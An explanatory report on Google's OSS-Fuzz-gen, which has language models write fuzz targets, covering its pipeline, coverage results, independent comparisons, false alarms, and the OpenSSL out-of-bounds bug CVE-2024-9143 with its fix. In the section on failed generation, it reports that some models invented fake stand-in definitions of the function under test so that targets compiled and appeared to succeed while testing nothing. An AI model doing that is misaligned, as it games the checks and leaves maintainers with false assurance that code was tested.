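# OSS-Fuzz-gen: Google's use of language models to write fuzz targets, and the OpenSSL bug CVE-2024-9143

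## What is OSS-Fuzz-gen, and how does it write a fuzz target?

OSS-Fuzz-gen is an open-source framework from Google that uses large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write fuzz targets for software libraries. A fuzz target is a short function that passes generated input to a library, so that a separate tool, the fuzzer, can run the library's code many times and watch for crashes. The framework extends OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that continuously tests open-source projects.

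Google announced the work in August 2023 and released the code publicly in January 2024. That November, Google's blog post *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) described an expanded version. By then the generated targets had led to 26 vulnerability reports, including one for CVE-2024-9143, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A CVE number is a public identifier for one disclosed vulnerability.

The model writes the fuzz target, an ordinary fuzzer runs it, and ordinary error-checking code detects the bug. Describing the project as "AI finding bugs" blurs these separate roles. A human programmer who had written the same fuzz target would have found the same bug with it.

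### Fuzzing, sanitizers and line coverage

Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs, most of them malformed, and watching for crashes and memory errors. A complete application can take such inputs as files. A library cannot run by itself, because it consists of functions for other programs to call, so somebody has to write the function that connects it to the fuzzer. For libFuzzer, the fuzzing engine that OSS-Fuzz-gen uses, this function must have the name `LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput`. Here is a working fuzz target for TinyXML-2, a small C++ library that reads XML files:

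```cpp
#include <cstddef>
#include <cstdint>
#include "tinyxml2.h"

extern "C" int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  tinyxml2::XMLDocument doc;
  doc.Parse(reinterpret_cast<const char *>(data), size);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function repeatedly in the same process, each time with a different array of bytes (`data`) and its length (`size`). The target creates an empty document, has the library parse the bytes as XML, and returns. It doesn't compare the result with an expected answer. If the library doesn't crash, the fuzzer moves on to the next input.

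According to its documentation, LLVM's *libFuzzer* engine makes those inputs by mutating samples from a collection called the corpus. Whenever a mutated input reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the engine adds it to the corpus and builds on it. The documentation's example is a toy function that checks for "H", then "I", then "!", and crashes only if it finds all three. Guessing three bytes at random would succeed about once in 16.8 million tries (256 × 256 × 256). But an input that starts with "H" executes one more line than the others, so the fuzzer keeps it and has only the next letter left to find. In the sample run, the last progress line before the crash shows a count of 1,832 inputs.

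Many bugs do not crash a program on their own. C and C++ do not check whether a program stays inside its arrays, so a read one byte past the end often returns whatever is stored there. Fuzzing therefore relies on sanitizers, which are checks that the compiler builds into the program. AddressSanitizer, the most common, stops the program when it reads or writes outside the intended memory (an out-of-bounds access) and prints where in the code it happened. The fuzzer then saves the input to disk so that a developer can replay the crash.

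Line coverage is the number or share of source lines that run at least once during fuzzing. Fuzzing can't expose a bug in a line that never runs, so low coverage means that much of the code is untested. High coverage doesn't show that the code is free of bugs, because a line can run thousands of times without receiving the particular value that makes it fail.

### Why fuzz targets were the bottleneck

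Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 in response to Heartbleed, a memory bug in OpenSSL that fuzzing could have caught (Chousos, 2025, *Intro to OSS-Fuzz-Gen*). Projects that join get continuous fuzzing on Google's machines. By August 2023, the service had more than 1,000 projects and had led to fixes for over 10,000 vulnerabilities. By May 2025, those figures were more than 1,300 projects and 13,000 vulnerabilities, according to *FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Purdue University and Google's OSS-Fuzz team.

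Yet in 2023 OSS-Fuzz covered only around 30% of an average project's code. More computing time would not have helped much, because a fuzzer cannot reach code that no fuzz target leads to. Google cited research in which adding fuzz targets was the most effective way to increase coverage. Writing targets was one of the few steps that nobody had automated, so maintainers, often volunteers, wrote them by hand. Google estimated that a person would have needed at least a day to match what its model did for TinyXML-2, and several years to do the same for every OSS-Fuzz project.

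The TinyXML-2 example makes the job look easier than it is, because its `Parse` function accepts raw bytes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) explain in *How Effective Are They?* that a target generally needs code to prepare the arguments and surrounding state, the call itself, and code to clean up afterwards. Preparation is the hard part. Some arguments can be any number, or zero. Others have to come from another function in the same library, whose own arguments need preparing first, and a few functions need a live network server to connect to. A target that builds an argument wrongly causes crashes that are not the library's fault, and one that never passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library finds nothing, however long it runs.

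### Five steps, automated in stages

Google divides a developer's work on a fuzz target into five steps, and the table shows which of them the LLM performed at each date.

| Step | August 2023 | January 2024 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft the fuzz target | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fix compilation errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Run it briefly and fix obvious runtime mistakes | No | No | Yes |
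| Run it for longer and triage the crashes | No | No | Yes, with human review |
| Fix the vulnerability | No | No | No |

Even the first version ran its targets and measured their coverage without human help, but it had no way to send runtime failures back to the model for correction. By January 2024 the framework had produced useful targets for 160 projects, but for many others it could not get a single target to work.

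### Choosing a function

Before the model writes anything, the framework picks a function worth testing. It relies on Fuzz Introspector, an analysis tool that the Open Source Security Foundation and the OSS-Fuzz team develop together. Korczynski and Korczynski (2023) explain in *Fuzz Introspector* that the tool reads the source code to work out which functions can call which others, and uses coverage data from fuzzing to see which lines ran. A large gap between the two results marks code that fuzzing could reach in principle but does not.

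OSS-Fuzz-gen's original selection rule, called "far reach, low coverage", prefers functions that lead into a lot of other code, little of which has ever run under the fuzzer. Fuzz Introspector's user guide *Get ideas for new fuzz targets* shows how to quantify this. The usual measure of a function's size is its cyclomatic complexity, roughly the number of independent paths through it. Suppose a function F1 calls F2, F3 and F4, and an existing target already reaches F4. The "undiscovered complexity" of F1 is the complexity of F2 plus that of F3. If those were 10 and 15, F1 would score 25, regardless of F4's complexity. In the networking library PcapPlusPlus, a search like this found functions with no coverage and an accumulated complexity of about 2,000.

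The variants use simpler clues. One rule in the project's README, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, looks for low coverage together with a "fuzz keyword" and "easy params". Words such as "parse" or "decode" in a function's name suggest that it handles outside data, and simple parameters make the target easier to write. Another rule starts from a project's tests, and another setting is called "All". The OpenSSL bug came from a run under "All", as did 16 of the 30 bugs in the README's list.

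None of these rules estimates how likely a function is to contain a bug. Castiglione, Maugeri and Bella (2025) criticise this omission in *Machine Learning for Vulnerability Detection as Target Oracle* and propose using a model trained to recognise vulnerable code to choose targets. They tried this on only one function, which they already knew was vulnerable, so it is unclear whether the method would pick better targets across many projects.

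A small configuration file describes the chosen function. Castiglione and colleagues tested `gdImageWebpPtr` in the graphics library LibGD. Its file gives the function's name, its two parameters with their types (an image and a pointer to an integer), its return type and the location of an existing fuzz target. The framework puts the new target in that location and builds it with the project's normal OSS-Fuzz setup. This saves a lot of work, but Chousos complains that it also required a project to be in OSS-Fuzz already and to have at least one fuzz target. An experimental branch for starting from scratch was still unreliable when he tried it in 2025.

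### Building the prompt

The standard prompt opens with the goal and some general warnings, followed by notes for the particular model, a few worked examples that pair a function with a human-written fuzz target, and finally the function to be tested. In August 2023 it contained little else. Models made up missing details, and Google came to see the lack of context as a main cause. It built an index of the source code across OSS-Fuzz so that the framework could automatically add type definitions, calling code and existing unit tests to prompts.

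Google's published example concerns `buffer_append_base64_decode`, a function that decodes base64 (a way of writing binary data as plain text) and appends the result to a buffer. The prompt instructs the model to write a fuzz target that compiles and really calls this function, and it gives the signature:

```c
unsigned char * buffer_append_base64_decode(
    buffer *, const char *, size_t, base64_charset)
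```

A model can infer from this line that the text and its length should come from the fuzzer's bytes, but not how to create a valid `buffer` or which values `base64_charset` allows. The type definitions list the allowed values. To show how to create the buffer, the prompt includes the function's source code, followed by the source of other functions that call it, so the model can copy how a working program sets up the buffer.

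Zhang and colleagues found evidence that such examples matter. They had five LLMs write 736,430 fuzz targets for 86 functions from 30 C projects, and varied what the prompt contained. Code snippets that used the function helped a lot, especially those from the project's own tests and example files, while adding the library's documentation helped little. A prompt with only the function's name solved 10% of the cases. The best strategy, which combined usage examples with repeated attempts and error correction, solved 91%, though "solved" means at least one good target out of as many as 40 complete attempts. The models were from 2023, and newer ones should need fewer tries.

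OSS-Fuzz-gen has a second way of building prompts, called "Test-to-harness", for turning an existing unit test into a fuzz target. A unit test already sets up the library correctly and calls it with fixed values, which is much of the preparation a fuzz target needs.

### Compiling, and sending the errors back

The framework extracts the code from the model's reply and tries to compile it. First drafts often fail. When Chousos used the experimental branch to have GPT-4 write a target for a date-parsing library, the result lacked the necessary header files and still had markup tags around the code.

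If the build fails, the framework sends the compiler's messages to the model and asks for a corrected version, up to five times. In one case that Google published, the model had written a target for the C++ web library httplib. The compiler rejected it because the code used a type called `MultiPartFile`, which httplib does not have, and marked a function as replacing an inherited one that did not exist. The model fixed both errors, which were easy to repair because the compiler gives the line and the reason for each.

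### The short run

Code that compiles may still use the library wrongly, so OSS-Fuzz-gen then runs the fuzz target for a short time. A crash within moments usually means that there is a mistake in the fuzz target.

Google's example is `sqlite3_blob_open`, a function in the SQLite database engine that opens a large binary value stored in a table. The model's first target called it on a database with no such table, and the program crashed on a null pointer. A compiler could not have caught this error because every type was correct. Given the failure, the model added code to create the table before the call, using a `CREATE TABLE IF NOT EXISTS` statement with table and column names from the fuzzer's input.

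Part of this stage came from outside Google. Zhang and colleagues sorted runtime failures into memory leaks, excessive memory use, timeouts, crashes, and runs in which coverage did not grow for a minute. The last category catches targets that run without errors because they test nothing. For each category, they wrote a repair prompt containing the relevant part of the fuzzer's log. They report that OSS-Fuzz-gen adopted their methods for checking, sorting and fixing these failures.

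None of these checks can detect a valid target that excludes the inputs needed to trigger a bug. In the LibGD experiment by Castiglione and colleagues, GPT-4 produced valid targets for `gdImageWebpPtr` at the first attempt, but the targets found no bugs. The function had a known bug that only a large image would trigger, and the model had put a fixed limit on image size, probably to keep the fuzzer from running out of memory. That precaution is sensible in most targets, but here it prevented the fuzzer from triggering the bug, and the researchers had to tell the model to remove the limit.

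### The long run and triage

A target that passes then gets a longer run on infrastructure such as ClusterFuzz, the system behind OSS-Fuzz. During this run, which doesn't involve the LLM, the fuzzer mutates inputs, the sanitizer checks for memory errors, and the framework compares the lines the new target covers with those the project's human-written targets already reach.

A crash during fuzzing can come from a bug in the project or in the fuzz target itself. Deciding which is called triage, and Google has the model do it, giving it the crash report, the target's source and the relevant project code. The model must first choose one of the two answers and then briefly explain its choice.

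In Google's example, AddressSanitizer had stopped a program inside snappy, a compression library, for reading memory that the program had already freed. The model correctly attributed the crash to the fuzz target, even though the top of the crash report listed snappy's own functions. The target had given snappy a list of pointers to blocks of data but had let the blocks be freed before snappy read them.

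One correct verdict isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and Google still had people review the results. It aimed to eventually do triage without human review, and suspected that its unreviewed crashes included more real vulnerabilities than the 26 it had reported.

The amount of triage results from how the framework chooses functions. Most OSS-Fuzz projects already have targets for their public functions, so the uncovered code lies deeper, in internal functions that rely on their callers to check the data. Amusuo and colleagues show a generated target for `crxDecodePlane`, an internal function of the photo library LibRaw. The function treats its first argument as a complete image structure and follows the pointers inside it. The target instead passes it up to 2,048 arbitrary bytes, which makes it crash. If every real caller supplies a proper image, no LibRaw user could hit that crash.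 Across 1,555 functions, they counted 4,835 crashes, and the system's own analysis marked 70% of them as false.

By 2025 the OSS-Fuzz team had rebuilt the framework around several LLM agents, which are models that can use tools and act on the results. One agent drafts the fuzz target and another refines it. Two more analyse coverage and crashes, using a debugger for the crashes. The cycle repeats until it finds a real bug, stops gaining coverage or reaches a set limit. Amusuo and colleagues added two agents. One works out beforehand what a function requires of its inputs, and the other checks whether a crash can be reached through the function's real callers. The crash check cut the number of reported crashes by 57% to 61%, which is an improvement only to the extent that the discarded crashes were false positives.

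As of November 2024, OSS-Fuzz-gen's workflow did not include fixing bugs, so the vulnerabilities its fuzz targets exposed went to each project's maintainers to repair. Google said it was working on automating this step with other researchers but had no results to share yet. In January of that year, it had described a separate experimental pipeline in which an LLM proposed patches for known bugs. The pipeline tested the patches and passed the best to a human reviewer, and it resolved 15% of the bugs it attempted.

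## How much new code did the generated targets reach, and how many bugs did they find?

Google measured what generated fuzz targets added to the human-written ones. The number of projects with gains grew from a few samples in August 2023 to 272 in November 2024. Google published much less about how often generation failed, or whether the framework did better than a plain request to the same model. Outside researchers have since tested both and found less favorable results.

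### Coverage, from TinyXML-2 to 272 projects

At first, the model's fuzz targets did not compile. Google reported in August 2023 that, after several rounds of work on the prompts, sample projects gained between 1.5% and 31% code coverage. TinyXML-2 gained the most, with its line coverage rising from 38% to 69% without any intervention by the team.

In the same experiments, a generated target for OpenSSL rediscovered CVE-2022-3602, an already public vulnerability in code that fuzzing had not covered before. Google did not say how many other known bugs its targets missed, so this result doesn't establish a detection rate.

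The January 2024 experiment was much larger, with more than 1,300 test cases from 297 projects. In 160 of those projects (54%), at least one generated target reached lines that the human-written targets had not. Google described the increase as "up to 29%", which was the largest gain in any project. The 160 projects include any with a gain above zero, and Google gave no average.

By November 2024, Google's generated targets had covered more than 370,000 previously uncovered lines across 272 C and C++ projects. That is an average of about 1,360 lines per project, though the gains were very uneven. Google did not say how many projects it had tried, so the success rate can't be compared with January's. It credited the improvement to better context in the prompts and to the added steps for running and repairing targets, but did not publish a test that measured the two effects separately.

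### Where the 7,000% gain came from

The November announcement reported that coverage of one project rose from 77 lines to 5,434, "a 7000% increase". The project was oneDNN, a library of building blocks for neural networks, according to the copy of the README on Ecosyste.ms. The README's coverage table also lists usbguard, a tool that controls which USB devices a computer accepts, where the generated targets reached almost the same number of new lines.

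| | oneDNN | usbguard |
|---|---|---|
| Lines covered by existing targets | 77 | 20,979 |
| New lines covered by generated targets | 5,434 | 5,463 |
| Relative gain | 7,057% | 26% |
| "Total project lines" | 210 | 3,564 |

The relative gain is the number of new lines divided by the number already covered. For oneDNN, 5,434 / 77 is 70.57, or 7,057%. The percentage is so large mainly because the existing targets covered so little. (The table counts all 5,434 lines as new, so the combined total should be 5,511.)

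In the last row, the 5,434 lines exceed the project total of 210 because "total project lines" counts only the code that the existing human-written targets compile and link. Linking joins compiled files into one program and normally leaves out library files that the program doesn't need. The existing oneDNN targets needed very little of the library. They covered 77 of their 210 lines, or 37%, which would look like reasonable coverage to anyone who didn't know how much code the total left out.

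When a new target calls a different function, the linker brings in the file containing that function and any files it depends on. Lines that run in those files count as newly covered, but the total stays at 210. Dividing the newly covered lines by that total would give a coverage gain of 2,588%. The table instead gives 96.67%, which doesn't fit the README's formula. The other five projects at the top of the table also don't fit the formula, but the remaining 15 do. The README does warn that additional code can produce high percentage gains.

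The line counts are therefore more informative than the percentages. Fuzzing reached over 5,000 lines of oneDNN that it had not reached before, a substantial gain, but the table doesn't include the library's full size, so readers can't calculate what share of it remains untested.

### The 30 reported bugs

The 26 vulnerabilities of November 2024 had grown to 30 in the README's later list:

| Type of bug | Number |
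|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds read | 19 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 2 |
| Out-of-bounds read and write | 2 |
| Use of memory after freeing it | 2 |
| Use of uninitialised memory | 2 |
| Stack buffer underflow | 1 |
| Remote code execution in Java | 1 |
| Denial of service through a regular expression | 1 |

An out-of-bounds read can crash a program or leak nearby data. An out-of-bounds write is usually more serious because it can corrupt memory that controls what the program does next. The list contains no severity ratings, and only the OpenSSL entry has a CVE number. Seven entries do not name the project, and maintainers had not yet triaged two of those, including the remote code execution bug. The total is therefore a count of reports, some of which may turn out not to be vulnerabilities.

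Targets generated with the default prompt found 27 of the 30 bugs. Two came from the prompt that converts unit tests, and one from the newer agent prompt. Google did not publish how many targets each prompt generated, so these counts don't show whether the agent prompt is worse at finding bugs.

It is also unclear which models wrote the targets. For every bug, the "LLM" column contains only "Vertex AI", Google's cloud platform for running models. The framework supported an older Google coding model called code-bison, several versions of Gemini, and OpenAI models. Without the model names, people outside Google can't tell how much of the progress came from better models.

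### How a covered function can still hide a bug

According to the README, existing OSS-Fuzz targets could not have reached any of these bugs, but they may still have run the buggy code. In cJSON, a small library for reading JSON data, a human-written target already fuzzed the function in which a generated target exposed a new vulnerability.

A fuzzer can change the bytes it passes to a target, but not the target's code. Suppose a target always adds a zero byte to the end of its input before passing it to a parser, and the parser has a bug that makes it read too far when the zero is missing. The fuzzer can run every line of the parser for years without triggering the bug. A second target that leaves out the zero could find the bug quickly without increasing line coverage.

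*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example of such a limit in the compression library zlib. The fuzz target called the function `deflate`, so `deflate` counted as covered. But part of `deflate` runs only if the program has first called `deflateSetHeader`, and the target never did, so no input could reach that part.

Human-written targets also contain mistakes that hide bugs. Sheng, Chen and colleagues used an LLM system to check 586 targets already running in OSS-Fuzz (*Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, 2026). They reported defects in 53, and the maintainers confirmed 45 of those. One OpenSSL target called functions in the wrong order. After the researchers corrected it, fuzzing exposed an out-of-bounds read that had been in OpenSSL's DES cipher code for more than 25 years.

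### A test against the model alone

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OSS-Fuzz-gen with four alternatives on 243 functions from OSS-Fuzz-gen's own benchmark, one from each of 65 C and 178 C++ projects. All the experiments used GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, as the main model.

A fuzz target counted as a success if it met all of these conditions:

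- It called the intended function and did not contain a fake version of it.
- It compiled and ran for 60 seconds without crashing.
- Code coverage increased during the run.
- It passed the semantic tests that Zhang and colleagues had developed in 2023 to check whether a target uses the function properly.

Each system had three attempts per function, and one success was enough.

| System | C | C++ | Average cost per success |
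|---|---|---|---|
| Model with error messages only | 60.00% | 55.06% | $0.138 |
| OSS-Fuzz-gen | 55.38% | 54.49% | $0.057 |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 69.23% | 64.04% | $0.077 |
| Sherpa | 18.46% | 24.72% | Not given |
| HarnessAgent | 87.69% | 81.46% | $0.215 |

(A passage in the paper's text gives lower rates for HarnessAgent, 81.53% and 75.84%, but the table agrees with the abstract.)

OSS-Fuzz-gen did slightly worse than the same model given only the function's declaration and its own error messages. OSS-Fuzz-gen succeeded with 133 functions and the model alone with 137, a difference that could easily be chance. The comparison also favoured the model alone a little, because it ran inside the framework of HarnessAgent, the researchers' own improved system, and so appears to have had better handling of build errors. Removing that feature from HarnessAgent lowered its success rate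 by 6 to 8 percentage points, more than the gap between OSS-Fuzz-gen and the model alone.

Still, the project information that OSS-Fuzz-gen adds to its prompts should have given it a clear lead, but didn't. OSS-Fuzz-gen did finish faster, in 4 hours 18 minutes compared with 11 hours 8 minutes for the model alone, and each success cost less than half as much.

Sherpa, which leaves the whole job to a general coding agent, did far worse than either. In a smaller trial, its agent often reused a project's existing target instead of writing a new one, and failed to repair build errors. So more freedom for the model did not by itself improve results. HarnessAgent also gives its model tools for searching the code, but keeps the fixed sequence of writing, compiling, repairing and checking.

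### Why generation failed

Missing context was one cause. In the smaller trial, on 85 C functions, Yang and colleagues added header files and examples of how other code used each function. Successes rose from 49 to 67 for GPT-5 Mini and from 50 to 64 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Usage examples helped more than any other information, but Fuzz Introspector, OSS-Fuzz-gen's source of context, was worst at finding them. When the researchers sent it the same queries that HarnessAgent had made, it returned something for 66% of requests for a function's definition but only 19% of requests for the places that use it. HarnessAgent's own search tools did so for 94% and 67%. This probably explains much of why the extra context helped OSS-Fuzz-gen so little.

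When a model lacks the information it needs, it may invent code to satisfy the compiler. Here is a simplified illustration, with a made-up function name:

```c
int parse_header(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  return 0;   /* invented stand-in for the library's function */
}

int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  parse_header(data, size);
  return 0;
}
```

This can compile, and it calls a function with the right name and never crashes, but it tests nothing because the library's real `parse_header` never runs.

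Yang and colleagues measured how often this happened in their own test set-ups, not in OSS-Fuzz-gen. With minimal context and no automatic check, 10 of GPT-5 Mini's 56 apparent successes contained a fake definition, as did 24 of DeepSeek V3.2's 61. With usage examples, the counts were 5 of 70 for GPT-5 Mini and 23 of 70 for DeepSeek. The researchers then added a check that rejects such targets and applied it to every system in the main comparison. Google's coverage totals should be less vulnerable to this problem, since a fake function reaches no new lines in the library.

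Models also invented supporting code. To test a message parser in BIND 9, a widely used DNS server, a target has to prepare a buffer with the project's `isc_buffer_init` function. The prompt did not mention that function, so the model made up its own, `create_buffer_mock`, which wrote to a field that the real buffer doesn't have. The target then called two outdated functions to clean up. The compiler's messages were little help, because searching for functions that don't exist finds nothing to show the model.

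Other failures came from the build setup rather than the model's code. Each OSS-Fuzz project has a build script made for its existing targets, and a new target may need a header or library that the script doesn't supply. If the system treats the resulting error as a mistake in the target, the model keeps rewriting code that was already correct. OSS-Fuzz-gen has seven rules for recognising particular errors and adding relevant information, but they miss many other types of error. HarnessAgent first tries building the new code in place of a different existing target, and adds missing header locations to the compiler's settings itself.

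### Other comparisons

Two studies from May 2026 measured coverage directly, and in both OSS-Fuzz-gen fell well short of human-written targets.

Sheng and colleagues selected 100 human-written targets that had passed their quality checks and used several systems to write replacements with the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their version of OSS-Fuzz-gen, adapted for the test, produced working targets in 64 cases, at an average cost of $2.43, and another 33 failed to build. The adapted version's mean line coverage was 10.8%, compared with 17.7% for both the human-written targets and the researchers' own system, QuartetFuzz.

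The average includes the 36 failures. If they all contributed zero, the 64 working targets averaged about 17%, close to the human figure, although the working targets may have been the easier cases. Getting a target to build seems to have been the main difficulty, even with a stronger model.

Lyu and colleagues gave each system a day to generate targets and another to fuzz with them, then counted the branches covered, meaning the alternative paths that code can take at each decision. On the 15 libraries that every system could handle, OSS-Fuzz-gen, using DeepSeek V3.2, covered 53,159 branches, while the human-written OSS-Fuzz targets covered 81,757 and the researchers' own FuzzAgent covered 137,900. OSS-Fuzz-gen was easier to set up than the three other existing generators they tested, but it still needed about five hours of manual work for each new library, whereas FuzzAgent needed none.

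These results are consistent with Google's because both studies measured how well generated targets perform on their own, while Google looked at whether they reach code that human-written targets miss. A generated target can cover less code than a human-written one and still be valuable if it covers different code.

Support for other languages may be less reliable. The README lists Java as supported, but *Coverage-Guided Multi-Agent Harness Generation for Java Library Fuzzing* (2026) reports getting no working target from OSS-Fuzz-gen on Java code, mainly because the framework had trouble extracting code from the model's replies. Several attempts to fix this did not help. *MASFuzzer* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) left OSS-Fuzz-gen out of its tests on the grounds that two newer tools already perform much better.

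All of these comparisons come from people presenting a competing system, who had more reason to tune their own tool than to tune OSS-Fuzz-gen. But the comparisons used different models, functions and measures, and OSS-Fuzz-gen was not among the best in any of them.

### False alarms

False alarms remain a problem even with a higher success rate. Yang and colleagues used HarnessAgent to search for new bugs in 11 widely used libraries. It produced working targets for 1,854 functions, and they fuzzed each for an hour. They found 15 real bugs and 43 false alarms, so errors in the fuzz targets caused about three in four reported crashes. The share of false alarms varied a lot by library. Four of the five crashes in liblouis, which translates text into braille, were real bugs, while all nine in the network library libpcap were false alarms.

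Many of the false crashes came from calling an internal function before the library was in the state that function required. Others came from invalid arguments or memory freed too early, as in the LibRaw and snappy cases. A 60-second trial run does not reliably catch these mistakes, because some appear only with particular inputs.

The most direct evidence on OSS-Fuzz-gen's false alarms is Amusuo and colleagues' analysis, which marked 70% of crashes as false. Rates for similar tools vary widely between studies. PromptFuzz, a generator that Lyu and three colleagues published in 2024, had a false-alarm rate of 13.6% in its original paper. When Lyu and colleagues tested it again in 2026, 84 of its 89 candidate bugs (94%) were false. The rate depends on the libraries, the length of the runs and the rules for counting a crash, so one study's percentage is weak evidence of how a tool will perform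 on another project.

Much of the burden falls on maintainers. When Sheng and colleagues contacted 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about working together on AI-generated targets and bug reports, 58% never replied. Those who did worried more about trust than about speed or coverage, because earlier automated tools had sent them many convincing reports of crashes that turned out to be caused by mistakes in the fuzz target.

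## What was the OpenSSL bug, and how serious was it?

CVE-2024-9143 was a missing check in the part of OpenSSL that handles binary-field elliptic curves, an uncommon option in public-key cryptography. If a program gave OpenSSL an invalid description of such a curve, the library could read and write outside an array. The OpenSSL project rated the severity Low because hardly any programs let an outsider supply a description that is invalid in this way.

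### Arithmetic in a binary field

Elliptic-curve cryptography creates signatures and shared keys by computing with points (x, y) on a curve. For most curves, the coordinates are whole numbers modulo a large prime. For a binary curve, they are polynomials of degree less than m whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. These polynomials are the elements of a field called GF(2^m).

A computer can store such a polynomial as a bitmask, with one bit for each coefficient. For example, x^2 + x is 110 in binary, or 6. Since 1 + 1 = 0 in this arithmetic, adding two polynomials is an exclusive OR (XOR) of their bits, and subtraction is the same operation.

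Multiplying two elements can produce a polynomial whose degree is too high. The software then divides by a fixed "field polynomial" of degree m and keeps the remainder. For example, if m = 7 and the field polynomial is x^7 + x + 1, then x^7 equals x + 1, because the field polynomial counts as zero. The product of x^6 and x^2 is x^8, or x times x^7, which reduces to x(x + 1) = x^2 + x. The arithmetic is the same for real curves, where m is in the hundreds.

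OpenSSL receives the field polynomial as a bitmask. A function named `BN_GF2m_poly2arr` converts it into a list of the exponents that occur, followed by -1 to mark the end:

| Field polynomial | Bitmask | In binary | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| x^7 + x + 1 | 0x83 | 10000011 | 7, 1, 0, -1 |
| x^7 + x^6 + x^5 + x^4 + x | 0xf2 | 11110010 | 7, 6, 5, 4, 1, -1 |

The second polynomial comes from a test that OpenSSL added with the fix. It has no constant term (the final "+ 1"), so it is divisible by x. A field polynomial must not have such a factor, because some elements would then have no inverse and division by them would fail. No legitimate curve uses such a polynomial, so ordinary use would never have exposed the bug.

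### Running past the end of the list

Another function, `BN_GF2m_mod_arr`, uses the list to reduce a number. On a 64-bit machine, its last stage works roughly like this:

```c
z[0] ^= zz;                      /* constant term */
for (k = 1; p[k] != 0; k++) {    /* remaining terms */
  n = p[k] / 64;                 /* which word of z to change */
  z[n] ^= zz << (p[k] % 64);
}
```

Here `p` is the list of exponents and `z` is the number being reduced, stored as an array of 64-bit words. The variable `zz` holds the part of the number whose degree is too high, shifted down by m places. The function handles the constant term separately, so the loop stops when it reaches the exponent 0.

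With the valid polynomial 0x83, reducing x^8 sets `zz` to 2. The constant term sets `z[0]` to 2. The next exponent is 1, so the loop shifts 2 left by one place to get 4, then XORs that into `z[0]`, which becomes 6. This represents x^2 + x, the correct answer. The next entry is 0, which ends the loop.

With 0xf2, the loop processes 6, 5, 4 and 1 without finding a 0. It then treats the -1 as another exponent, although C does not define a shift by a negative number. After that it reads `p[6]`, which is outside the array if the array has only the six elements this list needs.

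Whatever integer is in that memory becomes the next exponent. Suppose it is 1,000,000. Dividing by 64 gives 15,625, so the loop modifies `z[15625]`, an out-of-bounds write 125,000 bytes from the start of a number that may occupy only a word or two. The loop continues until it reads a 0 or the program crashes. If the number is already small enough, the function returns before it reaches the loop.

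### Why the count of terms didn't catch it

The conversion function returned the number of entries in the list, and its callers checked this count. The general-purpose function `BN_GF2m_mod` checked only that the count was not zero and that the list fitted into the array. For 0xf2, an eight-bit number, it reserved nine places in the array, so a count of six passed both checks.

The elliptic-curve code supports only field polynomials with three terms (trinomials) or five (pentanomials). 0xf2 has five terms, so its list, with five exponents and the -1, is the same length as the list for a valid pentanomial. The count doesn't show which terms are present.

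The count was also ambiguous. If the array had no room for the -1, the function left it out and did not count it. The six-term polynomial 0xf3 therefore gave a count of six as well when the array had six places. Its list contains a 0, so the reduction loop would stop correctly, but other functions look for the -1, which is missing.

Dukhovni (2024), in *Harden BN_GF2m_poly2arr against misuse*, corrected both problems in the conversion function, so the fix applies to every function that calls it. The lowest bit of the bitmask represents the constant term, so a polynomial without one is an even number, and the conversion function now fails for any even bitmask. The function also always counts the -1, so 0xf3 gives a count of seven and the curve code rejects it.

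Dukhovni also limited the degree, because an enormous polynomial could keep the processor busy for a long time. The new tests cover 0xf2, 0xf3 and a five-term polynomial that has a constant term but too high a degree. Apart from the tests, the patch added 20 lines and removed 8, many of them comments.

### From report to release

Google reported the bug on 16 September 2024, and Dukhovni's patch is dated 19 September. OpenSSL published its advisory, *Low-level invalid GF(2^m) parameters lead to OOB memory access* (2024), on 16 October.

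OpenSSL did not release new versions that day because it considered the severity too low. It published the patch in its public code repository and planned to include it in the next regular releases, versions 3.3.3, 3.2.4, 3.1.8 and 3.0.16. The older 1.1.1 and 1.0.2 series were also vulnerable, but OpenSSL provided fixes for them only to premium support customers.

Other suppliers had to update their own copies of OpenSSL. CIRCL's *CVE-2024-9143* (2024), a vulnerability entry from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, links to notices from Debian's long-term support team in October and November 2024. It also lists several Siemens industrial products. As of May 2026, it gave a fixed version for most of them but marked every version of one, the Linux subsystem of a controller module, as affected. A listing doesn't establish that an attacker can reach the bug in the product.

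### Severity

An attacker would need a program that accepts a field polynomial from an untrusted source and passes it to OpenSSL's low-level functions. Most programs accept only "named curves", where the other party sends the name of a standard curve and OpenSSL looks up the polynomial.

Some formats allow explicit curve parameters, including X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. But these formats encode the polynomial using the X9.62 standard. For a pentanomial, this encoding gives the degree and the three middle exponents, and a constant term of 1 is always implied, so a certificate cannot express 0xf2. OpenSSL knew of no elliptic-curve protocol that could carry the bad value, and concluded that a vulnerable application was unlikely to exist.

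The relevant internet standard prohibits explicit parameters in certificates, but Dukhovni pointed out that OpenSSL's code for TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, enforces the ban only after decoding the certificate. If the encoding had been able to express a polynomial without a constant term, the ban would have been enforced too late to help.

An earlier bug in the same source file shows how much this matters. Acunetix's *OpenSSL Resource Management Errors Vulnerability (CVE-2015-1788)* describes how a different kind of malformed binary field could send OpenSSL into an infinite loop. Remote attackers could trigger the loop by connecting, for example, to a server that asks clients for certificates.

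If a program did accept the bad value, the most likely result would be a crash. OpenSSL added that remote code execution "cannot easily be ruled out", meaning an attacker might be able to run commands on the machine. That caution is reasonable for any out-of-bounds write and isn't evidence that anyone has built a working attack.

Two organizations scored the bug on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave it the score of 4.3 in the CVE record. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-9143* gives a preliminary score of 3.7.

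| | CISA | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
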